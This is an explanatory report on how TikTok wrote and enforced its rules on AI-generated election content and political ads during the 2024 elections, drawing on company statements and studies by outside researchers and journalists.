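# TikTok's handling of AI-generated election content in 2024

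## TikTok's rules on AI-generated political content in 2024

TikTok is a short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Users do much of their viewing in the For You feed, which recommends videos from accounts they may not follow, so a clip from an unknown account can reach a large audience. More than 50 countries held elections in 2024, and by then cheap tools could produce a convincing fake video or voice. TikTok had most of its rules in place before the year began. It banned political advertising and required a label on realistic AI-generated content, meaning video, images or audio that AI made or significantly altered. It prohibited some of this content even with a label, and it directed voters to in-app pages with voting information. It rewrote its AI rules in May 2024.

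### The ban on political advertising

The political-ad ban is the oldest of these rules. Chandlee (2019), TikTok's vice president in charge of business with advertisers, announced it on 3 October of that year in *Understanding our policies around paid ads*. TikTok would refuse paid ads that promote or oppose a candidate, a current leader, a party or an issue at any level of government. Chandlee's reason was that paid political ads did not suit a light-hearted app.

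TikTok first enforced its ban on political ads by looking at the content of each ad. In September 2022 it added restrictions on whole accounts, described in *Updating our policies for political accounts* (Chandlee, 2022). Politicians and parties automatically lost access to advertising features, but government bodies could still buy ads for purposes such as a vaccination drive if they worked with a TikTok representative. All political accounts, including those of governments, lost access to tips, gifts, e-commerce and payments from TikTok's fund for creators. TikTok also moved to ban campaign fundraising, such as a video asking for donations or a link to a party's donation page. The ban on political ads also covers creators who take money to support or oppose a candidate.

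TikTok continued to allow unpaid political speech. In a May 2024 notice to advertisers, TikTok (2024) welcomed political posts from users and said that about 30% of Members of the European Parliament were on the app. Politicians also have some protection that ordinary users lack. Under TikTok's *Accounts and Features* (2024), they keep their accounts after repeated lesser violations, though TikTok temporarily removes the accounts from the For You feed and their followers' feeds. Moderators still remove a politician's violating videos as they would anyone's, and a single severe violation, such as a threat of violence, leads to a ban.

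TikTok's ban on paid political content does little about AI fakes, because people who post them from ordinary accounts usually pay TikTok nothing. Enforcement is also uneven. TikTok reviews ads before they run, but Fortune (2024) reported that the campaign group Global Witness got four banned ads through the first stage of that review in October 2024. Payments to creators are harder to detect because they can be made outside the app. In its half-yearly *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report, published under an EU code, TikTok gave no figure for undisclosed paid promotion by influencers for July to December 2024, citing insufficient data.

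### Two tests for AI-generated content

TikTok requires creators to disclose their use of AI when viewers could mistake the scene or person shown for real. It also prohibits some AI-generated depictions, even with disclosure.

The rules in force in January 2024 had taken effect on 21 April 2023, after TikTok (2023) announced them that March. On 17 April 2024, TikTok (2024) released a replacement, which took effect on 17 May. The table compares the two versions, from *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) and *Integrity and Authenticity* (2024), both chapters of TikTok's Community Guidelines.

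| Matter | From 21 April 2023 | From 17 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to label | AI-made or AI-modified media showing realistic scenes | Realistic-looking scenes or people that AI wholly generated or significantly edited; minor retouching, background changes and TikTok's own effects exempt |
| Public figures | No political or commercial endorsements; no breach of other rules, such as those on hate speech and harassment | No misleading content that falsely shows them taking a position on a political issue, a product or a matter of public importance; receiving political endorsement or condemnation; suffering degradation or harassment; or behaving criminally or antisocially |
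| News sources and crises | No specific ban; a general one on edited material that may mislead about real events | Specific bans on fake authoritative sources, such as a news organisation, and on fake crisis events |
| Unverified election claims | Out of the For You feed if they concern the outcome | Out of the For You feed if they concern the election at all |

In January, *Protecting election integrity in 2024* (Loftus, 2024) briefly summarized the company's rules, stating that TikTok did not allow misleading manipulated content, including AI-generated content of public figures "endorsing a political view". TikTok's report on the second half of the year has a much fuller list, but it repeats the May text almost word for word, so the change dates from 17 May, about three weeks before the European Parliament elections. Countries that voted earlier in the year voted under the older rules.

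TikTok described the revision as a tightening, and it mostly was. For instance, a fake video of a candidate committing a crime now broke a specific rule, whereas moderators would previously have had to apply a general one. But the new wording on endorsements is narrower. The 2023 version banned any AI-made endorsement by a public figure, while the 2024 version bans "misleading" content that "falsely shows" one, so a user could argue that a prominent label stops a fake from misleading anybody. TikTok's own introduction to the rule weakens that argument by saying that such content may be harmful "even when appropriately labeled". The definition of "misleading" does little to settle the question, because it concerns edits that change the composition, sequence or timing of material, which fits spliced footage better than a clip generated entirely by AI.

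Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* also describes deciding where to start requiring disclosure as one of TikTok's main difficulties. TikTok submitted the case study to Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group. TikTok replaced the 2024 guidelines on 13 September 2025. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, has since captured a far shorter clause, which bans AI-generated content that misleads about "matters of public importance" or harms individuals.

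### Three cases

Throughout 2024, TikTok prohibited realistic AI-generated videos of a candidate urging people to vote for a rival, even if they were correctly labelled. Before 17 May, such a video broke the rule against using a public figure for a political endorsement. Afterwards, it broke two rules, one against falsely showing a politician taking a position on an election and another against falsely showing a politician receiving an endorsement. The rules were less clear about comic versions. The 2024 guidelines allowed a public figure's likeness in "certain artistic or humorous settings", and one of the examples was a spoof about a politician. TikTok published no test for deciding whether this exception covered a fake endorsement with "parody" in the caption, so moderators would have to judge for themselves.

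TikTok counts AI-made cartoons as AI-generated content, but creators need not label them because nobody would mistake one for a photograph. However, the ban on showing public figures in degrading or criminal situations is not limited to realistic images. The creator of a cartoon showing a candidate in a prison cell can argue that it misleads no one and cite the allowance for spoofs. Under TikTok's *Enforcement* (2024), satirical and artistic work may also stay up in the public interest even if it would otherwise break a rule. In a 2025 submission to the States Assembly, Jersey's parliament, TikTok explained that it may still label such work or keep it out of the For You feed. Most political cartoons should stay up under these exceptions, though TikTok has to judge how degrading a cartoon can be before removing it.

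The hardest case is an audio clip in which an AI voice falsely announces that a candidate has withdrawn. A realistic voice needs a label, since the definitions cover sound as well as pictures. Whether TikTok prohibits the clip depends on whose voice it is. TikTok bans an imitation of a known newsreader as a fake authoritative source. It probably also bans an imitation of the candidate, if announcing a withdrawal counts as "taking a position" on an election, though the phrase fits awkwardly. If the narrator is anonymous, neither rule applies, which leaves the separate rules on election misinformation. Those list false claims about how, when and where to vote, who may stand, how the process works and who won, but not false claims that a candidate has withdrawn. TikTok could still remove the clip under its broader ban on misinformation that may result in "voter interference", or it could treat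 the claim as unverified, leave the clip up and keep it out of the For You feed.

### How a video gets its label

A video can get an AI label in three ways. The oldest relies on the person posting. *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content*, which TikTok published on 19 September 2023, introduced a switch that creators turn on when they post. Viewers then see the label "Creator labeled as AI-generated". Creators can also comply by adding their own caption, sticker or watermark. The weakness of this method is that a person who wants to deceive voters will leave the switch off.

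TikTok also labels content itself when a creator uses one of its own AI effects, since it knows that AI was involved. In September 2023 it added "AI" to the names of those effects and began testing an automatic label for other content in which it detected AI.

The third route opened on 9 May 2024, when TikTok announced in *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* that it would read Content Credentials, metadata in a standard set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. An image generator that follows the standard embeds in each file a record of how it was made. When someone uploads the file, TikTok's system finds the record and applies the automatic label "AI-generated", which the person posting cannot remove. *TikTok commits to labeling AI-generated content to combat misinformation* (Chapman, 2024) reported that the system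 handled images and video at first, with sound to follow. At launch, it would therefore have missed the AI voice in the third case above, whichever tool produced it.

Content Credentials work only if the generator writes a record into the file and the record is still there on upload. In 2024 many generators wrote none. According to the companies' own statements from about September, in AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company*, Adobe and Microsoft attached credentials to images from their generators, and OpenAI did so for its image model DALL·E 3. OpenAI had not yet added them to Sora, its unreleased video model, and Google was still "exploring ways" to use them in its products. Coverage was therefore better for still images than for video, TikTok's main format.

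Records can also be lost because they are stored as metadata alongside the picture. Filming a screen or taking a screenshot creates a new file with the same picture but no record. Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, argued in Fortune (2024) that the standard addresses this by combining metadata with watermarking and digital fingerprinting, so that one layer can back up another. The standard does combine them, but in May 2024 TikTok described only reading metadata. Invisible watermarking came later, and C2PA now lists it among the methods behind more than 3 billion labels on TikTok.

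TikTok was fairly open about the limits of automatic labelling. In a letter of 24 May 2024 answering nine questions from Mark Warner, then chairman of the US Senate's intelligence committee, TikTok (2024) warned that growth in automatic labels "may be gradual at first" because it depended on other companies adopting the standard. Its figures for the second half of the year support this, with creators still supplying more than two-thirds of the labels in the EU. Creators labelled 6.36 million videos there, while 2.97 million were labelled automatically, including videos made with TikTok's own effects.

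TikTok chose the words "AI-generated" for its labels with help from David Rand of MIT, whose research found that people in different countries widely understand the term. Viewers cannot tell from the term whether AI invented the whole scene or altered part of it, and TikTok conceded to Warner that labels can confuse viewers who lack context.

### What happens to a doubtful video

TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* says the company finds suspect videos through detection software, alerts from experts and fact-checking partners, searches for keywords tied to known fakes, and user reports. To report a video, a user presses and holds it, selects "Report", then "Misinformation", and then a category for deepfakes and manipulated media. By May 2024, more than 250 organisations also had their own reporting channel.

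TikTok can automatically remove a video that its software rates as very likely to break a rule. Misinformation often depends on context, so specialist moderators review many of these cases. They can check the claim against a database of earlier fact-checks or send it to a fact-checking partner, an outside organisation that judges whether the claim is true, false or unsubstantiated. TikTok may keep the video out of the For You feed during the fact-check. The partner only assesses the claim, and TikTok's moderators decide whether the video breaks the rules and remove it if it does. If nobody can establish the truth, TikTok may attach a warning label, ask people to reconsider before they share the video, and exclude it from the For You feed. After identifying a fake that breaks its rules, TikTok also tries to detect similar copies automatically.

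TikTok videos get much of their audience from recommendations, so exclusion from the For You feed is a real penalty. But an excluded video stays on the app, where followers can still see it and anyone with the link can share it.

TikTok had 17 fact-checking partners worldwide in January 2024, 18 in May and 19 in September. In May they covered more than 50 languages and 100 markets, which left few partners for any one country in a year when many countries held elections. Partners can check a false claim about polling hours by looking them up, but to debunk a fake recording of a candidate's voice they have to show that the candidate never said those words, which may take longer than the clip takes to spread.

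### Election Centres and the Tech Accord

TikTok also placed reliable information near doubtful content through Election Centres, which are in-app pages of voting information built with electoral commissions and fact-checking organisations. The American one, made with the nonprofit Democracy Works, covered all 50 states and Washington, DC. For the European elections, TikTok opened one in each of the 27 member states. People reach these pages through a banner on election searches or a bar at the bottom of election videos. Particular words and hashtags trigger the bar, so it can appear under both accurate and false videos. It links to a place where viewers can check claims, but doesn't indicate whether the video is accurate. TikTok counted more than 4.1 million visits to the Election Centres in its European campaigns in the second half of 2024.

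TikTok also joined its competitors in signing the Tech Accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. The accord had 20 signatories at first and later 27. AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote. This definition clearly covers a cloned voice in which a candidate falsely withdraws, while TikTok's own rules cover it only by interpretation. The accord's stated concern is the "intentional and undisclosed" use of such material, but TikTok went further and prohibited fake endorsements even when the creator disclosed them.

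The signatories made eight commitments. Four were to develop technology to limit the risks, including tools to trace where content came from; assess their AI models for possible misuse; try to detect deceptive election content on their services; and address what they found. The other four concern industry cooperation, openness with the public about their policies, work with civil society, and public education. The accord sets no common rule on what to remove. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) quoted the accord's standard as "reasonable precautions". The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

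With no enforcement, outsiders had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose. TikTok's letter to Warner is a typical example. TikTok described its products and partners in detail and reported that more than 37 million creators had used its labelling switch, the same figure it gave the accord's website four months later. Warner had also asked how much engagement TikTok's voter-education work was getting, and the company listed campaigns without giving a rate. When asked whether it would commit to a common database of violating content, TikTok named projects it had already joined and said it would welcome "the opportunity to join additional initiatives".

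## Votes outside the United States, February to July 2024

India held the largest election of 2024, from April to June, but TikTok had been blocked there since June 2020, when the government banned it and dozens of other Chinese apps on national-security grounds. TikTok therefore had no Indian service to moderate, and the campaign's AI fakes spread on other platforms. Global Witness (2024) and the digital-rights group Access Now tested false election ads on YouTube in India, and YouTube approved all of them.

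TikTok operated in Indonesia, South Africa and Mexico, but little is documented about how it handled AI content there. Its half-yearly reports on removals under its AI rules cover 30 European countries, according to Greer (2025), a TikTok policy director in Brussels. Indonesia voted on 14 February, under TikTok's older AI rules. The best-known AI material of the campaign was a cartoon avatar of Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidency, and those rules did not require labels on cartoons. South Africa voted on 29 May and Mexico on 2 June, both within 16 days of the new rules taking effect. Global Witness saw more enforcement in Europe and the United States than in Africa, Asia and South America. However, the failures it cited in India and Brazil were YouTube's, so the comparison is weak evidence about TikTok.

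### The European Parliament elections

TikTok's handling of the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June is much better documented. TikTok announced its plans on 14 February. *How TikTok Is Combatting Misleading Content Ahead of the European Elections* (Syed, 2024) reported that the 27 Election Centres would open in March in local languages. TikTok had 134 million monthly users in Europe and 6,000 people moderating content in EU languages, or about one moderator for every 22,000 users. It also ran a control centre from its Dublin office during the campaign. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that TikTok also took part in a rapid response system through which fact-checkers, civil-society groups and platforms exchanged information.

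TikTok later reported that in the four weeks up to and including the vote, it removed 43,000 pieces of content for misinformation and more than 2,600 for breaking its rules on civic and election integrity, according to RTÉ's *TikTok removed 43,000 pieces of misinformation content ahead of elections*. Neither figure is a count of AI-generated content, which TikTok handles under a separate policy. Some of the 43,000 may have been made with AI, but people can also spread false claims about migration or climate change, two of the themes TikTok listed, without it.

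TikTok added that it had removed over 96% of the misinformation before anyone reported it, and over 80% before anyone watched it. These percentages cover only the videos that TikTok found, so they could be high even if it missed many fakes.

The Irish Election Centre received more than 104,000 visits, and its search banners received more than 912,000 views. These figures don't measure whether the centre helped people recognise fakes.

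### The French snap election

On 9 June, as the European results came in, French President Emmanuel Macron called a parliamentary election with rounds on 30 June and 7 July. For this vote, TikTok did publish the number of videos it removed under its policy on edited media and AI-generated content, which was 469 in the weeks up to and including the two rounds. It also removed over 9,000 videos for misinformation and over 1,200 under its election rules. If the categories do not overlap, removals under the AI policy made up about 4% of the removals in all three.

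The count of 469 covers more than election deepfakes, because the policy also applies to footage edited misleadingly without AI and TikTok did not limit the count to videos about the election. A fake celebrity endorsement of a product could be among them. TikTok also gave no view counts for these videos, so it is unclear whether it caught them early or after they had spread.

The French news agency AFP was TikTok's fact-checking partner for France, and fact-checkers reviewed 161 videos before the vote. That is fewer than one for every 50 videos removed as misinformation. Most removals must have relied on moderators' judgement, earlier fact-checks or automatic detection, so the quality of those methods matters more than the number of partners.

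TikTok concluded that it had seen no major threats, and it detected no covert influence operation focused on the French vote. It did act against 636 impersonation attempts. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based research group, found an account that used the name and photo of Jordan Bardella, leader of the far-right National Rally, and posted videos very similar to those on his official account. Such an account can mislead people without AI by reusing genuine footage. TikTok removed the account after the group flagged it a second time.

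### Tests of the political-ad ban

In the four weeks up to and including the French voting days, TikTok also removed 3,360 ads under its political-ad ban. It did not say how many had already run. Global Witness tested the review process by submitting ads that TikTok should have rejected.

Global Witness' *Ireland* (2024) describes the larger test, in which the group submitted 16 ads aimed at Irish voters to each of TikTok, YouTube and X in May. One ad, quoted in Digital Watch's *TikTok fails disinformation test ahead of EU elections, study reveals*, claimed that election workers were altering ballots and told people to vote by text message. Another said that all polling stations would close because of contagious disease. TikTok approved all 16 ads, YouTube rejected 14, and X blocked all of them and suspended the account. Global Witness withdrew the approved ads before anyone could see them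 and complained to regulators about TikTok.

TikTok replied that its software had flagged all 16 ads as possible breaches and sent them for further review, where a single moderator approved them by mistake. It retrained the moderator and changed its procedures. If that account is right, the 16 approvals came from one person repeating the same error, so they are weaker evidence of a fault in the software than the number suggests. But it would also mean that one person could overrule the software on every ad weeks before an election, and that no later check caught the error.

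Global Witness also submitted an ad that made no false claims but broke TikTok's ban on political ads. The group paid £10, and the ad received 12,000 impressions before the money ran out, according to *TikTok fails 'disinformation test' before EU vote, study shows*, an AFP report carried by Briefly News. This is stronger evidence against TikTok than the 16 approvals because the ad ran.

TikTok did better in Britain, which voted on 4 July. Global Witness and the news outlet Democracy for Sale submitted four ads to TikTok and four to YouTube, based on election misinformation from Brazil, Denmark, Kenya and the UK. One came from a made-up "UK Election Authority" and threatened people who tried to vote without a special logo on their driving licence. The two platforms rejected the ads or suspended the accounts. Four ads are too few to show that TikTok had fixed the problem. In the American test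 that Fortune reported in October, banned ads again got past TikTok's first review.

None of these tests measured how well TikTok detects AI, because its ad policy prohibits any reference to an election. A reviewer should reject a political ad even if its claims are true and its images are real, and doesn't need to decide whether a voice is cloned.

### AI-generated content that researchers found

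The clearest European case on TikTok came in April 2024, when several accounts posed as fictitious young relatives of Marine Le Pen, the National Rally politician, and her niece Marion Maréchal, a candidate for the rival far-right party Reconquête. *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón, 2024) reports that the accounts used AI face-swapping, promoted nationalist views and endorsed both parties, and that some videos passed 600,000 views before disappearing from the app. The anonymous creator called it a social experiment meant to expose the dangers of deepfakes.

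TikTok's requirement to label realistic AI content clearly applied to these videos. Its ban on AI-made endorsements applied less clearly, because in April it covered public figures, and an invented niece is not obviously a public figure. A realistic AI-generated person with a famous surname could therefore campaign for a party without clearly breaking the ban.

Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón reviewed the European campaign as a whole for Democracy Reporting International and the Kofi Annan Foundation, drawing on researchers in eight member states, interviews and published studies. They found no significant and widespread use of generative AI, though they cautioned that nobody could determine its exact extent. Most of the AI-generated content they found was still images, and most of it had no label. Far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy were among the most consistent users of generative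 AI.

Little of that material was on TikTok. The Italian posts were on Facebook, X and Instagram, and the German ones mainly on Facebook. Apart from the fake relatives, the review's main TikTok example is an account that set concert footage to an AI-generated song celebrating Bardella. The account disclosed the use of AI on the longer version of the video but not on the shorter one. The criticism that platforms failed to label political AI content is therefore based mostly on posts on TikTok's competitors.

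*Artificial Elections* (Romano, Schueler and colleagues, 2024), a French study by the research group AI Forensics, examined posts from the official accounts of 38 parties and coalitions between 1 May and 28 June. Three investigators judged each suspect image independently and counted it only if their detection tools agreed. They found 51 posts with AI-generated imagery, all on Facebook, Instagram and X, including 33 from Reconquête. Neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of them.

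AI Forensics found no AI-generated images on TikTok, but the study's design made a low number likely. Only 11 of the parties and coalitions had a TikTok account in the sample, compared with 33 on X. The researchers sampled one official account per party on each platform, which excluded the personal accounts of politicians and their supporters, and they focused on still images rather than video. Still, Reconquête and National Rally both had TikTok accounts in the sample, so the result is some evidence that they did not post their AI posters there. AI Forensics' other work on TikTok in this period examined search suggestions, which it found could promote biased or misleading content.

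For *Generative AI and the German Far Right* (2025), Hiller and Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, collected 883 AI-generated posts by 92 far-right accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. The posts dated from April 2023 to November 2024, and only 4% had an AI label when the report was written. The researchers reported posts to the platforms, which had labelled none of those posts a month later.

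About 200 of the posts came from TikTok. TikTok had banned the federal account of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) in May 2022, so the researchers looked for material in the For You feed instead of starting from a list of party accounts. AfD politicians and local branches supplied 19% of the TikTok posts, compared with about half on Facebook, Instagram and X. Many of the rest came from supporters, who also re-upload videos so that copies remain if TikTok removes the original account.

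The researchers deliberately gathered similar numbers of posts from each platform except YouTube, so the sample cannot show whether TikTok had more of this material than its rivals. About 35 of the 883 posts (4 per cent) were labelled. Even if all of them were on TikTok, about four in five of the TikTok posts would have had no label. That share is not a failure rate, because TikTok requires labels only on realistic content and the sample included songs, memes and painting-like images. But it is consistent with a system that relies mainly on creators to label their own posts.

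During the British election campaign, the BBC created fictional profiles of young voters in contested constituencies and tracked what TikTok recommended to them. In June 2024, it reported that these recommendations included AI-generated fakes of party leaders, along with other misleading clips. This is evidence that TikTok recommended such videos as well as hosting them, but a small set of fictional profiles cannot show how often real users saw them.

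The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, later counted, across all platforms, 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and 11 in the European and French elections combined. These counts are far below TikTok's 469 removals in France alone because the institute counted only items that went viral, while TikTok counted every video it removed under a broader policy. Together, the figures suggest that AI fakes were common enough to need moderation but seldom reached a mass audience.

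### Fact-checks and user reports

German researchers tried to find out whether TikTok acted on what people reported to it. The German-Austrian Digital Media Observatory (GADMO) is a network of fact-checkers and academics that monitors platforms' promises under the EU code. For *Angstmache & Feindbilder* (Wegner, 2024), staff at four fact-checking organisations searched Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 3 to 14 June and collected 101 suspect posts. Twenty-two had a visible fact-check, all of them on Facebook or Instagram. A second search around the state elections in Saxony and Thuringia on 1 September found 121 posts, of which 28 had a fact-check, again none of them on TikTok.

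The gap is partly due to how the two companies use fact-checks. Meta attached the fact-checker's article to the post, while TikTok mainly uses the verdict in its own moderation. When a TikTok video has no notice, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether TikTok has checked and cleared it or never looked at it. In August, Meta added a fact-check to a misleadingly shortened clip of a police chief speaking after a knife attack in Solingen. Two TikTok posts of the same clip were still up a month later with no notice.

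On 7 June the researchers also reported five TikTok videos, as ordinary users would, that the fact-checkers considered false or misleading. They never received a reply. One video showed a fake supermarket leaflet advertising pyjamas that resembled a concentration-camp uniform. It disappeared on 2 July, more than three weeks later, and Wegner assumed that TikTok had reviewed and deleted it. Five reports are a tiny sample, but the lack of replies matters because TikTok lists user reports among the ways it finds suspect videos.

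Some of GADMO's other complaints are weaker. It reported three videos in which Green candidates asked for votes as political advertising that TikTok should not have allowed. TikTok's ban applies to paid political content, however, and Wegner found no evidence that the party had paid TikTok to promote the videos, although it had paid to run the same material on Facebook and Instagram. Wegner's criticism of TikTok's public ad library is more persuasive. Searches for "Die Grünen", "Olaf Scholz" and "Strack-Zimmermann" each returned the same 471,857 results, mainly commercial ads, so researchers could not use the library to check whether the ban was working.

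Deepfakes were rare in GADMO's European sample, with isolated cases linked to the war in Ukraine. The researchers found one TikTok post with an AI notice, a re-shared AfD ad that probably came from Facebook. In the September search they found three TikTok versions of a fake video in which Ricarda Lang, co-leader of the Greens, appears to hold back tears over her party's losses or her job prospects. None had an AI label. The researchers reported all three, received no reply, and found them still online on 27 October.

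One version of the Lang video had a link to TikTok's election information page. Hashtags can trigger this link automatically, and the post used the names of both states as hashtags, so the link does not show that TikTok had checked the video and failed to apply its labelling rule, as Wegner inferred. More likely, TikTok's system detected that the video was about an election but not that it was AI-generated. A viewer would have seen a prompt about voting under a fake video of a politician, with no warning that it was fake.

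*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, a broader evaluation by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), GADMO's parent network, was more favorable about TikTok's openness. EDMO researchers checked what Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok had reported for January to June 2024 and surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries. They called TikTok "a more promising case" on media literacy because it documented more national campaigns and fact-checking partnerships, and they credited it with publishing how many researchers in each country used its data tools. However, they found too little evidence that its fact-checking worked, and the experts considered the platforms' efforts as a whole very limited. The evaluation covered eight of the code's commitments, on media literacy, research access and fact-checking, but not the one under which TikTok reports its handling of AI-generated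 content.

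## The United States election campaign of 2024

As TikTok prepared for the American election on 5 November, it was also in court fighting a law that could ban the app in the United States from early 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The app had more than 170 million American users. For the election, TikTok applied the moderation and labelling rules it used elsewhere, ran an Election Centre and, from September, maintained a public page on enforcement.

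### The Election Centre and the Integrity Hub

TikTok opened the American Election Centre in January with the nonprofit Democracy Works. By 4 September, two months before the vote, it had received more than 7 million views, according to *Continuing to protect the integrity of TikTok through the US elections* (Loftus, 2024). Some people will have viewed it more than once, so it had reached at most about 4% of TikTok's American users. TikTok did not say how many of those views came from a prompt on a misleading video.

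In September TikTok added detailed answers to common voting questions and information about what was on the ballot. It also arranged for the Associated Press to supply live results in November, which viewers could use to check claims of victory. MediaWise, a media-literacy programme, made videos on spotting misinformation, and the fact-checking group Factchequeado was to release Spanish ones later.

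TikTok already required American politicians, parties and government bodies to have a verified badge, as Loftus had explained in January, and it now also made them use two-step verification. This makes it harder to hijack a candidate's account and post a fake under the candidate's own badge, a risk that labels do not address. TikTok also gave more than 27 organisations access to its special reporting channel and set up an advisory group of experts on elections, extremism and voter protection.

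On the same day, TikTok launched the US Election Integrity Hub, where it promised continuous updates on its enforcement. In its statement to the AI Elections Accord, the company said the updates would cover removals of AI-generated content that broke its rules, but gave no number. Social Media Today looked at the removal updates in September and remarked that "a lot more AI-generated material" seemed to be appearing over time, also without giving a number. A rise in removals could mean that people were posting more fakes or that TikTok was getting better at finding them.

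### Anonymous accounts with AI narrators

On 22 February, a narrator in a TikTok video announced as breaking news that Donald Trump was withdrawing from the presidential race. The video had more than 161,000 views before TikTok removed it. Trump had not withdrawn, and by 12 March he had enough delegates to win the Republican nomination. Swann (2024) investigated the video and several similar accounts for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact in *Social media accounts use AI-generated audio to push 2024 election misinformation*.

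The accounts all used sensational headlines on red backgrounds, clips or photos of famous people, and an unseen narrator. Other videos falsely reported that Trump had suffered a heart attack and that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, was in hospital with gunshot wounds. The oldest account had videos from November 2023, and the newest began posting on 1 March. Together, the accounts had posted hundreds of videos and drawn hundreds of thousands of views, likes and followers.

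PolitiFact asked two specialists to analyse five of the videos. Hafiz Malik of the University of Michigan-Dearborn ran them through his detection tool, which classified the audio in four as synthetic and gave a low-confidence result for the fifth, flagging only parts of it as fake. Detection tools make mistakes, but algorithms used by Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo also classified most of the five as AI-generated.

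None of the TikTok videos that PolitiFact reviewed had an AI label, although some had a link to election information, as did the fake Ricarda Lang video in Germany.

TikTok removed the videos and accounts after PolitiFact, one of its fact-checking partners, alerted it. PolitiFact had found the accounts through that partnership, so the referral process worked even though labelling had failed. By then, people had already watched the video claiming that Trump had withdrawn. Finding the video was harder than checking its claim, since anyone could look up whether Trump was still running.

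The case also shows how TikTok handled a type of clip that its AI rules barely covered, in which an anonymous synthetic voice falsely announces a candidate's withdrawal. TikTok's spokesperson cited the policy on harmful misinformation, under which whether a claim is false matters more than where the voice came from. PolitiFact also found two YouTube accounts with similar videos and tens of thousands of followers, and YouTube removed them after PolitiFact contacted the company.

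NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, identified 41 TikTok accounts in English and French that used AI voiceovers to mass-produce political misinformation (Palmer and Huet, 2024, *TikTok Content Farms Use AI Voiceovers to Mass-Produce Political Misinformation*). Between March 2023 and June 2024, the accounts posted 9,784 videos, which received over 380 million views. Some accounts used identical scripts read by different AI voices. None of the false or misleading videos that NewsGuard identified had an AI label on 4 July 2024.

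TikTok had removed 14 of the 41 accounts by 8 July and removed another eight after NewsGuard asked for comment. Nineteen were still active on 10 July. The total of 380 million views includes French accounts and videos about European politics and the war in Ukraine, so it does not measure American exposure. Still, the network was far larger than the one PolitiFact had found, and TikTok's response was less complete, at least in the first few days.

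For *Foreign TikTok Networks Are Pushing Political Lies to Americans* (2024), Wall Street Journal reporters set up a dozen automated accounts across the country that watched more than 60,000 videos in the For You feed. The reporters noticed that AI voices in false videos about Trump repeated the same odd phrases, such as "Old Donnie", and used these phrases to find 91 accounts that had posted more than 3,000 videos in one month. Nearly all of the automated accounts received some of these videos, in some cases within hours of being set up.

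TikTok confirmed that the accounts belonged to several separate operations in China, Nigeria, Iran and Vietnam. It said it had removed almost half of them before the newspaper contacted it, and it deleted more afterwards, but the automated viewers kept receiving videos from nearly identical accounts. Removals had little effect because operators could open new accounts with the same script and a different voice.

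At least some of this activity was done for money. TikTok linked many of the accounts to a Vietnamese network of about 650, some of which were exploiting its programme that pays creators by views. NewsGuard found that 18 of the 41 accounts it studied appeared to qualify for payments. TikTok's ban on earnings for political accounts did not cover these anonymous ones, so it may have been paying for some of the political falsehoods that its moderators were trying to remove. The Journal estimated that the 91 accounts it studied could have earned about $10,000 at the lower end of TikTok's rates.

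### Debunked fakes that stayed online

In September, ISD, the research group behind the German far-right study, searched Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok for copies of 12 widely debunked fakes (Frances-Wright and Meyer, 2024, *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content*). It found 154 posts that the platforms had neither removed nor properly labelled, with a total of 51 million impressions. Facebook and Instagram did not show impressions, so the true total was higher.

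The examples that ISD described were spread unevenly across the platforms.

| Content | Where ISD reported it | Reach that ISD gave |
|---|---|---|
| AI images of Taylor Swift and "Swifties for Trump" | TikTok and X, among others | 17.2 million views on the two combined |
| AI image of a crowd at a Harris-Walz rally | All five platforms | More than 17,000 likes on Instagram |
| AI-generated content about Tim Walz | All five platforms | 1.5 million views where platforms showed them |
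| Edited photo of Kamala Harris in a suggestive outfit | All five platforms | None given |
| Fake video of Harris speaking incoherently | X, Instagram and YouTube | More than 1.6 million views on X |
| Video of Joe Biden swearing, with a cloned voice | X and Instagram | More than 28 million views on X |
| Altered video of Harris and Walz with a communist sign | X and Instagram | 400,000 views on X before a note appeared |

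The Biden video received more than half of the 51 million impressions, and ISD did not find it on TikTok. If the total includes all the figures in the table, TikTok's share was at most about 21 million, and probably much less, because the 17.2 million views of the Swift images include views on X.

The Swift images reached TikTok's users, and TikTok's rules did not treat them all the same way. The rules prohibited a realistic fake of Swift holding a pro-Trump flag, even with a label, because it falsely showed a public figure taking a political position. A picture of invented fans in "Swifties for Trump" shirts needed a label but did not clearly break that ban. When Swift endorsed Harris on 10 September, she said the fakes of her supporting Trump had prompted her to make her choice public.

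The 154 posts do not give a failure rate for TikTok or any other platform. ISD did not publish a count for each platform, and it searched for copies that were still online, so it could not know how many TikTok had already removed. The sample also included material edited without AI, such as the photo of Harris, to which the AI-labelling rule might not apply.

The study is more useful as a check on whether platforms could recognise fakes that were already well known. In May, TikTok had told Senator Warner that it continuously searched for reposts of AI content it had removed. Copies survived, so either these searches missed some or TikTok had never removed the originals. Frances-Wright and Meyer pointed out that Google's reverse image search could find many of the duplicates. They also suggested that the platforms might not systematically detect AI content at all, but their sample cannot establish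 this because it contained only posts the platforms had missed.

### Documented takedowns

Few of TikTok's removals in the United States can be matched to particular videos or accounts, and those described above mostly involved anonymous narrators. There is especially little evidence of TikTok removing fakes of a candidate's own face or voice. ISD did not find the fake Harris speech or the Biden video on TikTok, but TikTok may have removed them, or few people may have posted them there.

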